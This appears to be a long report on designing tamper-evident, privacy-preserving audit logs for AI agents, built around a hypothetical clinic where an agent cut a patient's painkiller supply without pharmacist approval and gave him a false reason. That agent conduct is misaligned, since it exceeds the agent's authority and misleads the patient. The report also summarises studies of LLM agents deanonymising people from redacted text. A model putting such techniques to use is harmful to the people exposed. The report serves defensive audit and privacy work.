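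*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) tested these weaknesses on an artificial log of 10,000 events. A simple chain detected edits and deletions at nine of ten positions. It missed those at the last entry, because no later entry contained its hash. Grouping entries into batches and hashing each batch caught these too. But if an operator kept two complete histories and showed a different one to each person, only a copy of the hash held outside the operator's control revealed it.

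### Keeping Anna's words outside the chain

The formula uses the digest of Anna's report but not the words themselves. The clinic can therefore store the words elsewhere and delete them without breaking a link. Deletion alone would still leave them in old backups, so the clinic should also encrypt them. It can do this in five steps:

1. Generate a random key and a random number, called a salt, for this message alone.
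2. Compute the digest from the salt and the message together: *d₁* = H(salt, message).
3. Encrypt the message and the salt under the key. Put the encrypted text in a content store and the key in a separate key store.
4. Add an entry to the chain with the digest and a neutral description, such as "information from another person".
5. To erase the message, destroy the key, delete the encrypted text wherever possible and add a new entry recording the erasure.

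Destroying the key is called crypto-erasure because it makes every remaining copy of the encrypted text unreadable. A 256-bit key takes 32 bytes, so a million separate keys would need only 32 megabytes.

Before the erasure, an auditor with the key can decrypt the message, recompute the digest and confirm that nobody has changed it. Afterwards, the auditor can still confirm that the agent used information from another person, reduced the supply without a pharmacist and gave Ben a false reason. But nobody can prove what Anna wrote. If she later produced a screenshot, the clinic could not check it against the digest, because the salt would be gone.

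The clinic could also abuse this procedure by destroying Anna's key just after Ben complained, and every link in the chain would still match. When the clinic suspends deletion for a complaint or lawsuit, it must protect the keys too. Someone who had no part in the decision should approve every erasure. The erasure entry should give the legal ground, the date of the request and the person who approved it, so that an auditor can notice if erasures tend to follow soon after complaints.

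*Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for people and agents working together, also recommends using references, hashes and encrypted stores rather than putting personal content in unchangeable entries. It acknowledges that it does not fully solve confidentiality.

### How existing systems handle erasure

*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a working system close to this design, a gateway that checks who sent a message and whether that person may trigger the action an agent is about to take. The gateway runs on a separate machine that the agent has no credentials for. It adds every decision to a hash chain built with the formula above, and it encrypts the messages, tool inputs and results.

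When an entry passes its retention period, aiAuthZ clears the encrypted text but keeps the row, marks it as redacted and adds the redaction to the hash chain. The chain can still be verified because its hashes cover digests and decisions, not the encrypted text. Checking and recording a decision took at most 0.03 milliseconds in Kodathala's tests, so speed is no reason to avoid such a log.

Kodathala calls this crypto-erasure, but the system erases the encrypted text and keeps the master key, because that key protects everything else. If last night's backup contains Anna's encrypted message, anyone with that backup and the master key can read it. A clinic using aiAuthZ would need to add a separate key for each message.

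Agent Flight Recorder gives each event its own key, but it derives a key for each batch of events from a master secret, and then derives the event keys from the batch key. Deleting the key to Anna's message would not make the message unreadable, because the software can derive the key again. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore say that the operator must destroy or replace the batch key. But the software can regenerate the old batch key as long as the master secret survives, so the clinic would also have to replace the master secret and re-encrypt everything it wanted to keep. Random, independent keys for each event would avoid this.

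*NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes software that collects a whole agent run into a package, removes the secrets it recognises, and seals the package with a signature and a trusted timestamp. A signed note lists what the software removed and where. In tests, the software removed all 14 types of planted password and access key. It also destroyed three of nine harmless items that looked similar, such as a document fingerprint, until Seyedkazemi Ardebili corrected the rules.

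This works for a secret with a recognisable format. The software would not detect "my brother is selling his painkillers", and Anna may not ask for erasure until months after the clinic has sealed the package. NovaFabric also supports storage that prevents anyone from deleting a file before a set date. A clinic that used such storage for Anna's words would first have to encrypt them under a separate key.

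Redactable ledgers let an operator change an entry without breaking the chain. Some use a chameleon hash, which lets anyone with a secret key replace the text with different text that has the same hash. The operator could replace Anna's message with "erased at the sender's request", and every link would still match. But the operator could also change "no pharmacist approved it" to "a pharmacist approved it" in the same way. Splitting the key between the clinic and an outside body would reduce the danger, but a clinic whose honesty is in question should choose a design that lets nobody replace text unnoticed.

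| Design | How it removes Anna's message | What survives | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| aiAuthZ | Clears the encrypted text from the live database | The decision and a digest | The master key still opens old backups |
| Agent Flight Recorder | Replaces the keys above the message's own key | The event's time, tool name and digest | The operator must re-encrypt everything it keeps |
| NovaFabric | Removes recognised secrets before sealing | A signed note of each removal | It does not recognise ordinary confidences |
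| Redactable ledger | Replaces the text without changing its hash | A valid chain, with no sign of the change unless the system logs it | Whoever holds the secret key can falsify the record |

### Proving part of a record to Ben

Ben may want proof that the clinic's letter matches its original record, but the clinic cannot show him the whole record without exposing Anna. A hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, lets the clinic release some fields and prove that they belong to the original.

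Suppose the clinic records the decision as one entry with four fields:

- A: the supply fell from 28 days to 7
- B: no pharmacist approved the change
- C: the source was Anna, the patient's sister
- D: Anna's exact words

The software gives each field its own salt and hashes the two together, which produces *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. It then combines the hashes in pairs:

*ab* = H(*a*, *b*)

*cd* = H(*c*, *d*)

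root = H(*ab*, *cd*)

The root goes into the chain as the entry's digest. To prove A and B without revealing C or D, the clinic gives Ben the first two fields, their salts and the single hash *cd*. He computes *a*, *b* and *ab*, combines *ab* with *cd*, and checks that the result equals the root. If the clinic had altered either field after recording the root, the result would not match.

The proof stays short even for a large record. To prove one field out of 1,000, the clinic needs to supply only about ten other hashes. The clinic can also erase C and D by destroying their keys and salts, while keeping *cd* so that it can still prove A and B.

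The clinic could choose unfairly which fields to release and still produce a valid proof. If a fifth field recorded that Ben's collection dates were normal, the clinic could withhold it and every hash would still match. The clinic should therefore give Ben a list of the kinds of fields in the record, in words that do not identify Anna. He can then ask an independent reviewer to check the fields he has not seen.

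Agent Flight Recorder applies the same idea to whole events. An operator can hand an auditor the keys to three events out of a thousand without opening the others. But anyone who obtains a batch key can open every event in that batch, and Bindschaedler and colleagues warn that the key could be subpoenaed. A clinic that receives such a subpoena should offer the keys to the relevant events and ask the court to limit the order to those.

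### Guessing what a digest hides

Although nobody can run a hash function backwards, anyone can guess the input and check whether it produces the same hash. Suppose the clinic had stored an unsalted hash of the source's name. Ben's lawyer receives the chain during the lawsuit and hashes each of the 200 names in Ben's phone. A laptop can do this almost instantly, and the matching hash identifies Anna as the source.

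A full sentence is harder to guess, but models often write memories in a standard form, such as "Anna reports that her brother sells his painkillers". Testing 10,000 possible wordings for each of the 200 names would take two million hashes, which a computer can calculate in seconds. Destroying the key to the encrypted message would not help Anna, because anyone with the digest could still check guesses against it.

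A random 128-bit salt prevents this. Someone who does not know the salt would have to try up to 2¹²⁸ salts (about 3.4 × 10³⁸) for each name, which would take about ten billion billion years at a trillion guesses a second. But if the clinic stores the salt next to the digest, the lawyer again needs only 200 guesses. The design therefore encrypts the salt together with the message and destroys the key to both. Kodathala does not mention a salt, so a clinic that adopts aiAuthZ should add one.

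Guessing the message behind a salted hash is impractical but not impossible, because a computer with unlimited power could eventually find the salt. A "perfectly hiding" cryptographic commitment hides the message more strongly. A commitment is a value that fixes a message without revealing it, and in a perfectly hiding scheme the same value could stand for any possible message. Once the clinic destroys the random number used to make the commitment, no amount of computing can show that it stood for Anna's message. But someone who broke the underlying mathematics could make the commitment appear to match a different message. For a clinic's log, a salted hash is simpler and probably sufficient.

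### What regulators hold about hashed and encrypted data

The EDPB's *Guidelines on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026) became final on 7 July. They cover ledgers shared by several participants, but their treatment of hashes and encryption is also a useful guide for a private chain. According to PPC Land's *EDPB forces blockchain firms to avoid storing personal data on chain* (2026), the guidelines treat even a salted hash of personal data as personal data. Under the guidelines, an unsalted hash generally gives too little protection on a public blockchain. Encrypted data also remain personal data, according to the National Law Review's account of the 2025 draft. Destroying the key makes them unreadable only until someone breaks the encryption.

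If an operator cannot delete data from a blockchain, it must anonymize the data when someone makes a valid erasure request. The data left on the chain must not identify the person directly, and the operator must erase any data elsewhere that would allow indirect identification. The five-step design is meant to do this by leaving a digest and a neutral description and destroying everything needed to interpret the digest.

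No regulator has promised that this is enough. During the consultation, some respondents asked for particular cryptographic methods to be recognized as fully compliant, and the EDPB (2026) replied that they had misread the guidelines. *Federated Sovereign Transport Protocol (FSTP)* (2026), which also deletes content and keeps its hash, leaves open whether the method satisfies Article 17.

The neutral description could be a bigger legal problem for the clinic than the digest. Ben may recognise Anna from "information from another person" if the entry is dated the day after they argued. The entry is then not anonymous, and the clinic needs an exception in Article 17 to keep it. It could cite its duty to keep a record of Ben's treatment, or his possible legal claim. It should write down which reason it relies on and when that reason will expire.

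The guidelines advise against putting personal data on a blockchain where this conflicts with data protection principles, and they favour ledgers with controlled access over public ones. Agent Flight Recorder publishes only one 32-byte hash for each batch of events. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that this would cost $2.30 per 100,000 events on a low-cost network built on Ethereum, a public blockchain, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself. Publishing a hash of a whole batch is much safer than publishing a digest of Anna's message, but nobody can withdraw the hash if the clinic later discovers that it forgot the salts.

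The clinic has little reason to take that risk. Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that a public blockchain is justified when the parties have not agreed on a neutral body to hold the hash. For internal audits, they think storage that nobody can overwrite is enough. If the parties have agreed on an auditor, a timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler. *Mandato* (2026), another design for agent logs, proposes timestamps from a provider qualified under EU law, which would give the clinic's log a legal presumption of integrity. The provider would receive a hash every night, but none of Anna's writing.

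### Backups and the agent's memory

Crypto-erasure fails if a copy of the key survives. Suppose the clinic backs up its key store every night and keeps each backup for 90 days. For up to 90 days after the erasure, anyone who restores an old backup can recover Anna's key and read her message.

The clinic could back up the key store separately and keep those copies for seven days, so that Anna's message would become unreadable within a week. But if the key store failed and nobody noticed for more than seven days, the clinic would lose every confidence it holds, including evidence that Ben needs. It should test the key backups every day and tell Anna when the last copy of her key will expire. After restoring any backup, staff should also repeat the erasures listed in the chain, because the restored system will not include erasures made after the backup.

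The agent's memory is harder to erase, because the model has already written Anna's report into a fact and a summary. If each of those has its own key, destroying the key to her original message leaves both readable. Ameur and colleagues tested this by planting secrets in messages and then erasing those messages. An attacker with all the stored files and current keys recovered 70 of 71 secrets after ordinary deletion, and 67 when every item had its own key.

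Their system, Linera, reduced this to zero. It computes each memory's key from the keys of everything the model was given when it wrote that memory. Once the operator destroys the key to Anna's message, the software can no longer compute the keys of the fact, the summary or their embeddings. These items become unreadable, including copies in old backups, and the clinic doesn't need to find them. Destroying the key does not erase anything that had already left the system, or a second message in which Anna repeated the accusation.

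This protection also destroys memories unrelated to the secret, because the model may have seen Anna's message while writing about something else. If the model wrote a memory from *f* messages and the operator erases a random share *p* of all messages, the memory survives with a probability of about (1 − *p*)*ᶠ*. Erasing 1% of messages should therefore destroy about 73% of memories written from 130 messages (1 − 0.99¹³⁰), but only about 4% of those written from four. The measured losses were close to this, at 73.0% when the model summarised whole sessions and 3.8% when it worked from windows of four messages. The model also gave better answers with the shorter windows. An operator can have the model rewrite lost memories from the remaining messages, which takes one model call for each affected session or window.

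The same rule would affect Ben's record at the clinic. The model had seen Anna's report when it wrote its reason for cutting his supply, so if Linera protected that reason, erasing Anna's message would erase the reason too. The clinic should therefore have ordinary software write the essential facts about the decision, such as the change from 28 days to 7 and the missing approval, and store them outside Linera. A person should decide whether the clinic must keep the model's reason as part of Ben's treatment record, and remove anything in it that concerns only Anna.

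### False and missing entries

A hash chain protects whatever the software first put into it, true or false. If the agent's memory recorded Anna's suspicion as a fact, the chain will preserve the mistake. An employee could also invent a message from Anna and add it as a new entry. Seyedkazemi Ardebili warns that anyone who holds NovaFabric's signing key can sign a false record, and that no later check will detect it.

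Giving Anna a receipt when she sends her message would make this harder. aiAuthZ issues one as a square barcode containing a hash of the message and a code that the gateway can verify. But the gateway uses the same secret key to create and check the code, so a dishonest clinic could forge a receipt. A digital signature would be better because the clinic would sign with a private key and anyone could check the signature with the public key. The receipt should also use a salted hash and avoid describing the message, since Ben might see it on Anna's phone.

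Missing entries are just as hard to detect, because an action that never reaches the recorder leaves no gap in the chain. In a large test of NovaFabric, the server reported success for 41,774 uploads but wrote nothing to its index database, which had no tables because an earlier setup step had failed. The uploaded records were safe, but neither the server's replies nor its error log showed that the index was empty.

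The clinic can find some missing entries by comparing the chain with a system the agent does not control. Every month, it could check that each change in the pharmacy's dispensing records has a matching entry in the chain. If Ben's supply fell to seven days and the chain contains no matching decision, the clinic knows that its recorder missed something or that someone bypassed it.

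## Redacting the record and testing whether the source can be identified

The hash tree lets Ben check that the fields he receives are genuine, but he may still work out from them who reported him. Before showing him any part of the record, the clinic has to redact it by removing or replacing whatever would expose Anna. Software can easily delete her name, but it is much harder to be sure that the remaining details don't identify her.

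### Five ways to redact

Suppose Anna's message had been more specific, and the agent's reasoning trace contains this passage:

> Anna (07700 900123) says her brother Ben sold painkillers at his flat on 3 May. Ben has never collected early, but Anna's report justifies caution.

The table lists five methods, roughly from weakest to strongest, with what each might leave.

| Method | How it works | What the passage becomes |
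|---|---|---|
| Pattern matching | Rules remove text with a fixed format, such as phone numbers | Anna (NUMBER) says her brother Ben sold painkillers at his flat on 3 May. Ben has never collected early, but Anna's report justifies caution. |
| Name recognition | A trained model finds names, places and dates, and software masks them | PERSON (NUMBER) says her brother PERSON sold painkillers at his flat on DATE. PERSON has never collected early, but PERSON's report justifies caution. |
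| Consistent placeholders | Each person keeps the same label throughout | SOURCE 1 (NUMBER 1) says her brother PATIENT 1 sold painkillers at his flat on DATE 1. PATIENT 1 has never collected early, but SOURCE 1's report justifies caution. |
| Rewriting by a model | A language model makes identifying details vaguer | Someone who knows the patient says he sold painkillers this spring. He has never collected early, but the report justifies caution. |
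| Summary in place of text | A person or model writes a short account, and the clinic withholds the original | The agent relied on one unconfirmed report, although the patient's collection dates were normal. |

The first three methods leave in the words "her brother", so anyone who knows that Ben has one sister can identify the source. Redacting by name recognition also leaves an auditor unsure who had never collected early. Rewriting and summarising remove both problems, but the reader then has to trust whoever chose the new words. The hash chain cannot verify the new wording because its digests cover only the original text, so an independent reviewer should be able to compare the new version with the sealed original.

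In *RAT-Bench*, Krčo, Yao and colleagues (2026) compared 12 redaction tools on invented texts, including transcripts of medical appointments. They had a model try to recover personal details from each redacted text, and counted a person as re-identified if it recovered something like a name or phone number, or enough other details that fewer than five people in the US were likely to share them. When the texts gave details in a standard form, the model still re-identified 44% of people on average. That rose to 69% when details appeared in unusual forms, such as slang or a partly masked number. When the texts merely implied details, redaction lowered the rate only from 32% to 28%.

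A redaction tool can also work less well in some languages than in others. Presidio, Microsoft's widely used name-recognition tool, left 48% of people identifiable in a set of English texts, 88% in Spanish and 86% in Chinese. A clinic whose patients write in several languages should test its tool in each of them.

Consistent placeholders are most useful when a person or program still has to work with the redacted text. *SlotGuard* (Xia and Park, 2026) describes software that sits between an agent and its model's provider. Before a transcript leaves the operator's computers, the software replaces private values with labels that show each value's type. A file path, for example, loses the user's name and the sensitive file name but keeps the folder "legal" and the ending ".pdf". Passwords become made-up strings in the same format. Each value keeps the same label throughout a session, and the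 software restores the real values on the operator's side when a tool needs them.

Xia and Park tested SlotGuard on 200 tasks with four models. The models completed 93.5% to 100% of the tasks with the original text and 89.5% to 100% with SlotGuard. When the software used generic labels such as "PATH" instead, every model completed 2.5%.

SlotGuard also tracks connections between values. In a test with 852 planted credentials, a reader could reconstruct 23.5% of them when ordinary placeholders were used, because some had been split across the transcript, and none when SlotGuard was used. But SlotGuard finds connections through keywords and patterns and does not try to catch paraphrases, so it could replace "Anna" everywhere and leave "the woman who moved her appointment". Xia and Park say it is not full anonymisation, and they did not test it against a capable attacker or on the kinds of things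 people confide.

The clinic can use the consistent labels in the logs its auditors read, but it should restart the numbering for each case. If Anna is SOURCE 1 in every log, a reader who identifies her in one log can identify her in all of them. An auditor who wants to know whether one person has reported several patients can ask the clinic to check that separately.

### Counting the possible sources

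Removing Anna's name protects her from people who don't know her. To measure how well it protects her from Ben, the clinic needs to estimate her anonymity set, which is everyone who could be the source given the text and what the reader already knows. An engineer at the hosting company could match "her brother" to millions of women, but Ben could match it only to Anna.

Suppose three people know enough about Ben's painkillers to have reported him: his flatmate, a neighbour and Anna. Anna and the flatmate were at the flat on 3 May, and the neighbour was away.

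| What the clinic tells Ben | Who could be the source | Size of the set |
|---|---|---|
| "A relative reported sales on 3 May" | Anna | 1 |
| "Someone reported sales on 3 May" | Anna or the flatmate | 2 |
| "Someone told us that you were selling tablets" | Anna, the flatmate or the neighbour | 3 |
| "A routine check found a problem" | Nobody, because the statement is false | None |

The last version protects Anna best, but the clinic must not use it. The third version is true, but it leaves out the date, which Ben would need to show that he was at work that afternoon.

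Even a set of three possible sources can give little protection if one person stands out. Suppose Ben thinks Anna is eight times as likely to have reported him as either of the others, because of their quarrel over money. He then gives her a probability of 8 / (8 + 1 + 1), or 80%. If the flatmate denies reporting him and Ben believes it, Anna's probability rises to 8 / (8 + 1), or about 89%. The clinic should therefore look at the highest probability as well as the number of people.

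Ben can also learn something without singling anyone out. *Practical and Ready-to-Use Methodology to Assess the re-identification Risk in Anonymized Datasets* (2025) gives the example of a group in which everyone in their twenties has a cold, so knowing a member's age is enough to learn the illness. If all three possible sources were Ben's relatives, even "someone told us" would reveal that a relative had reported him.

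Krčo and colleagues took their threshold of five people from existing guidance, including a British standard for health data. The clinic cannot meet it here, because only three people could have made the report and no truthful wording can raise that number. Vague wording also casts suspicion on the flatmate and the neighbour. If Ben might be violent, widening the set of possible sources puts more people at risk, so the clinic should consider withholding the accusation and not using it against him.

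The clinic can estimate the set in six steps. Someone who is allowed to open the sealed entry should do this.

1. Name the reader and write down what that person knows. Ben knows who visited him on 3 May, who is angry with him and what the clinic's earlier letters said. He may also be able to open Anna's patient account.
2. List everyone who could have known about the sales. Clinic staff will guess badly, but Anna can help, so a pharmacist should ask her who else saw or heard about them when following up her report.
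3. Go through the text and cross off anyone whom a detail rules out. Check dates, places, relationships, pronouns and turns of phrase. A black box the width of four letters fits "Anna" but not "Christopher".
4. Estimate how likely the reader would think each remaining person is, allowing for quarrels and other motives.
5. Consider what the reader could do next. Ben can question his flatmate, and he can ask the clinic for more records.
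6. Remove or blur the detail that rules out the most people, then count again. If Ben needs that detail to answer the accusation, no wording will solve the problem, and the clinic needs Anna's consent or an outside decision.

### Whether a model can find the people to protect

A clinic with thousands of logs will want a model to do some of this work. The model would first have to detect that a log about Ben also exposes Anna. Hussain and colleagues tested eight models on this kind of judgment, using 97 short invented scenarios, such as someone sharing a group chat or a calendar entry. Six detected more than 90% of the time that the information belonged to several people. But seven scored below about 74% on identifying the secondary subjects (the other people the information exposes), and five scored below about 77% on judging whether sharing it was appropriate.

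The two largest Qwen models did much better on that last question, at 91% to 96%, but they identified the secondary subjects only 61% to 73% of the time, so they often answered correctly without identifying the people the answer protected. The test may also overstate their ability, because the correct answer was "no" in every scenario. A model that always refused would score 100%, but a clinic that used it would withhold Ben's entire file, including the parts it has a duty to release.

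All eight were open models from the 2024 Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Larger Qwen models were generally more accurate in judging whether to share, so current models may well score higher. Hussain and colleagues leave newer models to future work.

The closest evidence on newer models comes from a different task, anonymizing interviews. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) describes a system called AURA, which rewrites only the risky passages in an interview. When AURA looked for eight fixed types of detail, such as age and occupation, attackers still identified between 3 and 14 of 53 people, depending on the models used. When a model with web search first added details specific to each interview to that list, attackers identified between 0 and 7. Newer models can evidently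 spot many identifying details that standard lists omit. However, a web search would not reveal that Anna was the only relative at the flat on 3 May.

### Identifying strangers from redacted text

A stranger who reads a redacted log starts without knowing who the source might be. That used to protect most people, because finding an unnamed person took hours of skilled work. With language models that can search the web, it now takes little time or skill.

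In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews about how people use AI at work, after redacting some details. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, selected 24 in which scientists mentioned published work and had a model search the web for it. The model found the right publications for six interviews. Some were single-author theses, which identified the interviewee. Each attempt cost less than 50 cents and took about four minutes. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the release of their transcripts, and described the redaction as "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

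In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) estimate that their agent identified 9 of 33 scientists in the same collection and gave two wrong answers. They also tested it on 338 users of Hacker News, an online forum, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn pages. They gave the agent a summary of each person's posts without names, account handles or personal links. It identified 226 of them (67%) and named the wrong person for 25, at a cost of $1 to $4 each. These users had not tried to hide their identities, so they were probably easier to identify than most.

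Success rates are much lower when nobody selects the promising cases first. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, searched all 1,250 of Anthropic's interviews and confirmed matches for 43, or 3.4%. Because nobody could be certain who the interviewees were, they then invented 822 interviews based on real people's public web pages. The five best set-ups, which used models from 2026, each identified 47% to 48% of the people. Three open models identified 15% to 28% without searching the web, so cutting off a model's internet access does not remove the risk.

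Wen and Li next tested several defences on 143 of the interviews that at least one model had solved. Name recognition reduced the average success rate from 75.1% to 62.0%, but at least one model still succeeded on 85.3% of the interviews. Paraphrasing the text as well reduced the average to 45.9%. They also trained a small model on records of earlier attacks to find the passages that made people identifiable. Removing those passages reduced the average to 35.1%.

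Replacing true details with false ones did about as well, at 34.2%, though several models detected the contradictions and discounted them as transcription errors. The clinic cannot use this method on Ben's record because a false date could lead him to gather proof of his whereabouts for the wrong day.

A failed attack can also hurt someone. When a model's search results contained the right name but the model chose another answer, it named a specific wrong person 81.6% of the time. Ben's flatmate could be misidentified in the same way.

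These results cover people who have written about themselves online. Anna's visit to the flat is probably not on the web, so a stranger would find her harder to identify than a scientist describing a published project. Long conversations about someone's career carry a greater risk of identifying them, and the ChatGPT conversations that OpenAI de-identified for the *New York Times* lawsuit may include many of those.

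Someone with private knowledge of the people in a record is more likely to recover redacted details. Charpentier and Lison (2025), in *Re-identification of De-identified Documents with Autoregressive Infilling*, masked names, dates and other details in invented clinical notes and had a model fill them back in. The model restored 19% of the masked details exactly when it had access to patients' structured records, 42% when it also had the other clinical notes, and 91% when those notes included the original.

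They also tested whether software could place the right patient among its ten best guesses out of 85. Random guessing would succeed about 12% of the time. The software succeeded 57% of the time using the masked notes alone, and 78% after the model had filled in the gaps using the other notes. The notes were synthetic and may have contained unintended clues, so real ones could be harder to match. But Ben has only three candidates to consider. If he gives the redacted log to an AI agent that can read his messages and calendar, the agent can check each candidate against every date in the log.

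### What redaction costs an auditor

An auditor, by contrast, worries that the redacted log no longer shows what went wrong. In *When Only the Final Text Survives*, Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested one part of this, whether an auditor can still tell which of several agents wrote each passage. Replacing names and email addresses with labels barely changed the accuracy of these attributions.

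The reason was a watermark. As each agent wrote, the software slightly shifted its choice of words according to a secret key, and an auditor with the keys could detect the pattern. Redaction removed a few words and left the pattern in the rest. But when Nian and colleagues removed the agents' names from transcripts without watermarks, the best method's success in identifying the agent responsible for a failure fell from 54% to 4%. With watermarks, it fell to 24%. The clinic can avoid this loss by leaving agents' names and version numbers in the log, which reveal nothing about Anna.

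We can learn little from the watermark result about whether an auditor could judge why an agent made a decision, because the reason is in the content, which redaction changes. For example, a tool might turn "Anna saw him sell tablets" into "a report of sales".

The study by Li and colleagues includes the closest test of how much information redaction removes. They listed facts about each speaker's background and about what the speaker said, then had a model check how many pairs of these facts a reader could still recover after redaction. The table compares this count with how many of the 53 speakers three attacking models identified.

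| Method | Speakers identified, out of 53 | Paired facts still recoverable |
|---|---|---|
| Name recognition (Presidio) | 26–40 | 95.6% |
| One rewrite with detailed instructions | 23–33 | 96.5% |
| One rewrite with short instructions | 11–18 | 87.0% |
| Repeated rewriting until a model can no longer guess personal details | 10–12 | 66.3% |
| AURA, with risks specific to each interview | 0–7 | 72.0–76.1% |
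| Random word changes at the strictest setting | 0 | 0.0% |

AURA preserved 96% to 98% of the facts about what people said, so most of the lost facts were about who they were. A researcher studying attitudes to AI might accept that loss, but an auditor of Ben's case could not, because the source's relationship to Ben is part of the evidence. All facts are also weighted equally in an average, although losing the word "saw" could change the auditor's verdict.

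No published study seems to have compared auditors' verdicts from full and redacted logs of the same decisions. A clinic could run a small comparison. Suppose two pharmacists read the full logs of 40 past decisions and agree on 36. A third pharmacist reads the redacted logs and agrees with the first on only 28. Redaction may have changed about eight verdicts, but some of the gap could come from the third pharmacist's own habits. To check this, the readers should swap roles on a second set of cases. The clinic should also include some decisions with known faults, because the most worrying result would be auditors approving them from redacted logs. Forty cases are enough to reveal a serious problem but too few to detect a slight one.

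### Tests to run before release

*A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset* (2026) sets out three signs the European Commission named, in its rules for anonymising search records under the Digital Markets Act, that too much risk remains. An attacker might choose a person and find some of their records, choose a record and find the person, or identify many people by fairly simple means. All three can happen at the clinic. An employee who knows Anna could search the logs for her, Ben could start from the entry about his tablets, and someone who obtained the whole archive could run a model over it.

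British guidance recommends a "motivated intruder" test, in which someone tries to identify people with ordinary skills and resources. According to Krčo and colleagues, the latest version asks organisations to consider language models too. The usual intruder has no inside knowledge, so the clinic also needs a tester who thinks like Ben. It can run these six tests:

1. **Leftovers.** Add invented names, nicknames, misspellings and phone numbers to a test copy, redact it and search for them. None should remain, including in file names, account numbers and text hidden under black boxes.
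2. **Strangers.** Ask at least two models with web search to identify the people in the redacted log. One is not enough, since attackers in Li and colleagues' study identified between 26 and 40 speakers from the same redacted interviews. Use a provider whose contract forbids keeping the text. Read the search history as well as the answer, because when Wen and Li told models to respect privacy, 37% of the responses that withheld a name came after a search that had found it.
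3. **Insiders.** Give someone the redacted text and a list of what Ben knows, and ask who reported him and how sure they are. Set the highest acceptable probability beforehand, and lower it if Anna faces violence.
4. **Combination.** Put the new release beside everything Ben already has, including letters, app entries and earlier copies. If one version says "another person" and the next says "a relative", he can combine them.
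5. **Truth.** Compare each sentence with the original. Redaction may make a statement vaguer, but "routine check" fails.
6. **Usefulness.** Ask a second person whether Ben could answer the accusation from this text, and ask an auditor whether the evidence justified the decision.

An automated tool can run the first two tests on every log. The other four need people, so the clinic should reserve them for records it is about to give to a patient, a court or an outside auditor. The clinic should repeat the tests before each new release, because Ben may have learned more since the last one, and it cannot take back a copy he already has.

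## Letting auditors check decisions without reading every confidence

The clinic can put careful redaction and testing into a single letter to Ben, but an auditor who wants to know how the agent generally treats relatives' reports has thousands of decisions to check. The auditor rarely needs to know who said what. The clinic therefore needs rules about who may open the record, and ways to check the agent without opening most of it.

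### Who may read the record

The clinic pharmacist who reviews changed prescriptions can usually work from records with the names replaced. The privacy officer needs the sealed entry when Anna or Ben complains. Both already have a duty to keep patients' information confidential. An outside auditor may not have that duty, so the clinic should put it in a contract that also states what the auditor may open, which AI tools may process the text and when the auditor must delete any notes. HIPAA requires a contract of this kind when an auditor handles patients' information on behalf of an American clinic.

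Regulators can demand more. Article 21 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to give an authority access to the system's automatic logs on a reasoned request. This duty, like the logging duties, starts in December 2027 at the earliest, but data protection authorities already have similar powers.

Article 78 of the Act, which has applied since August 2025, requires everyone involved in applying the Act to keep what they learn confidential. It lists interests to protect, such as trade secrets, source code, investigations and national security. The list does not include people like Anna, but it is not exhaustive, and data protection law covers her anyway. Another rule in the article helps her more: authorities may request only data that are "strictly necessary" for their work and must delete them when they no longer need them. A clinic that receives a request can reasonably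 offer the logs with names replaced and ask whether the authority needs more. Article 78 probably does not bind an auditor whom the clinic hires for its own purposes, so the clinic's contract with the auditor has to require confidentiality.

### Whether AI companies' new auditors will see conversations

The company that supplies the clinic's model may soon have outside auditors too. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have each agreed to hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026, under a voluntary accord signed with the White House in September. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

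The accord concerns the safety of models, not decisions about individual people. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the companies should monitor their models for risks such as hacking and biological threats, and the outside auditor assesses whether those controls work. An auditor could do much of that without opening a customer's chat.

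Two of the companies have given details. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations that will work inside the company. They may use model checkpoints (saved versions of a model), source code, training data and monitoring systems, among other things, according to an OpenAI description quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The first assessments focus on models during training and internal use, so ordinary ChatGPT conversations are not their main subject. Assessors could still see some of these conversations in the training data, because OpenAI trains on users' chats by default.

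Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), adds that the six researchers have company laptops and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to redact a few kinds of information, including customer data, which suggests that METR may come across such data.

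So the terms reported so far do not give outside auditors the job of reading users' conversations, but some auditors will probably see a few. Critics want auditors to have wider access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think OpenAI's programme falls far short of the access it promised. According to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), companies have committed to opening their deployment, where customers' conversations are, as well as their training. The critics have a good reason to want this, since a model may treat real customers in ways that never show up in training, but it would also expose more confidences to outsiders. An open letter with more than 100 signatories, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), calls on evaluators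 to disclose the nature of their access, which would at least let users find out whether an outsider may read their chats.

None of these auditors will check why Ben's supply fell, because that decision belongs to the clinic. But the clinic can copy the term that lets METR say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. The clinic's auditor could then keep Anna's name out of a report and still warn readers if the clinic had used her privacy to hide a finding.

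### Seven designs compared

| Design | What goes in | What the auditor learns | What people must trust | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiered access | The full record, split into levels | Whatever the approved level contains | The people who approve requests | Misuse at a level nobody asks to open |
| Random sampling | A few full records | What happened in those cases, and an estimate for the rest | Whoever draws the sample | Rare misuse |
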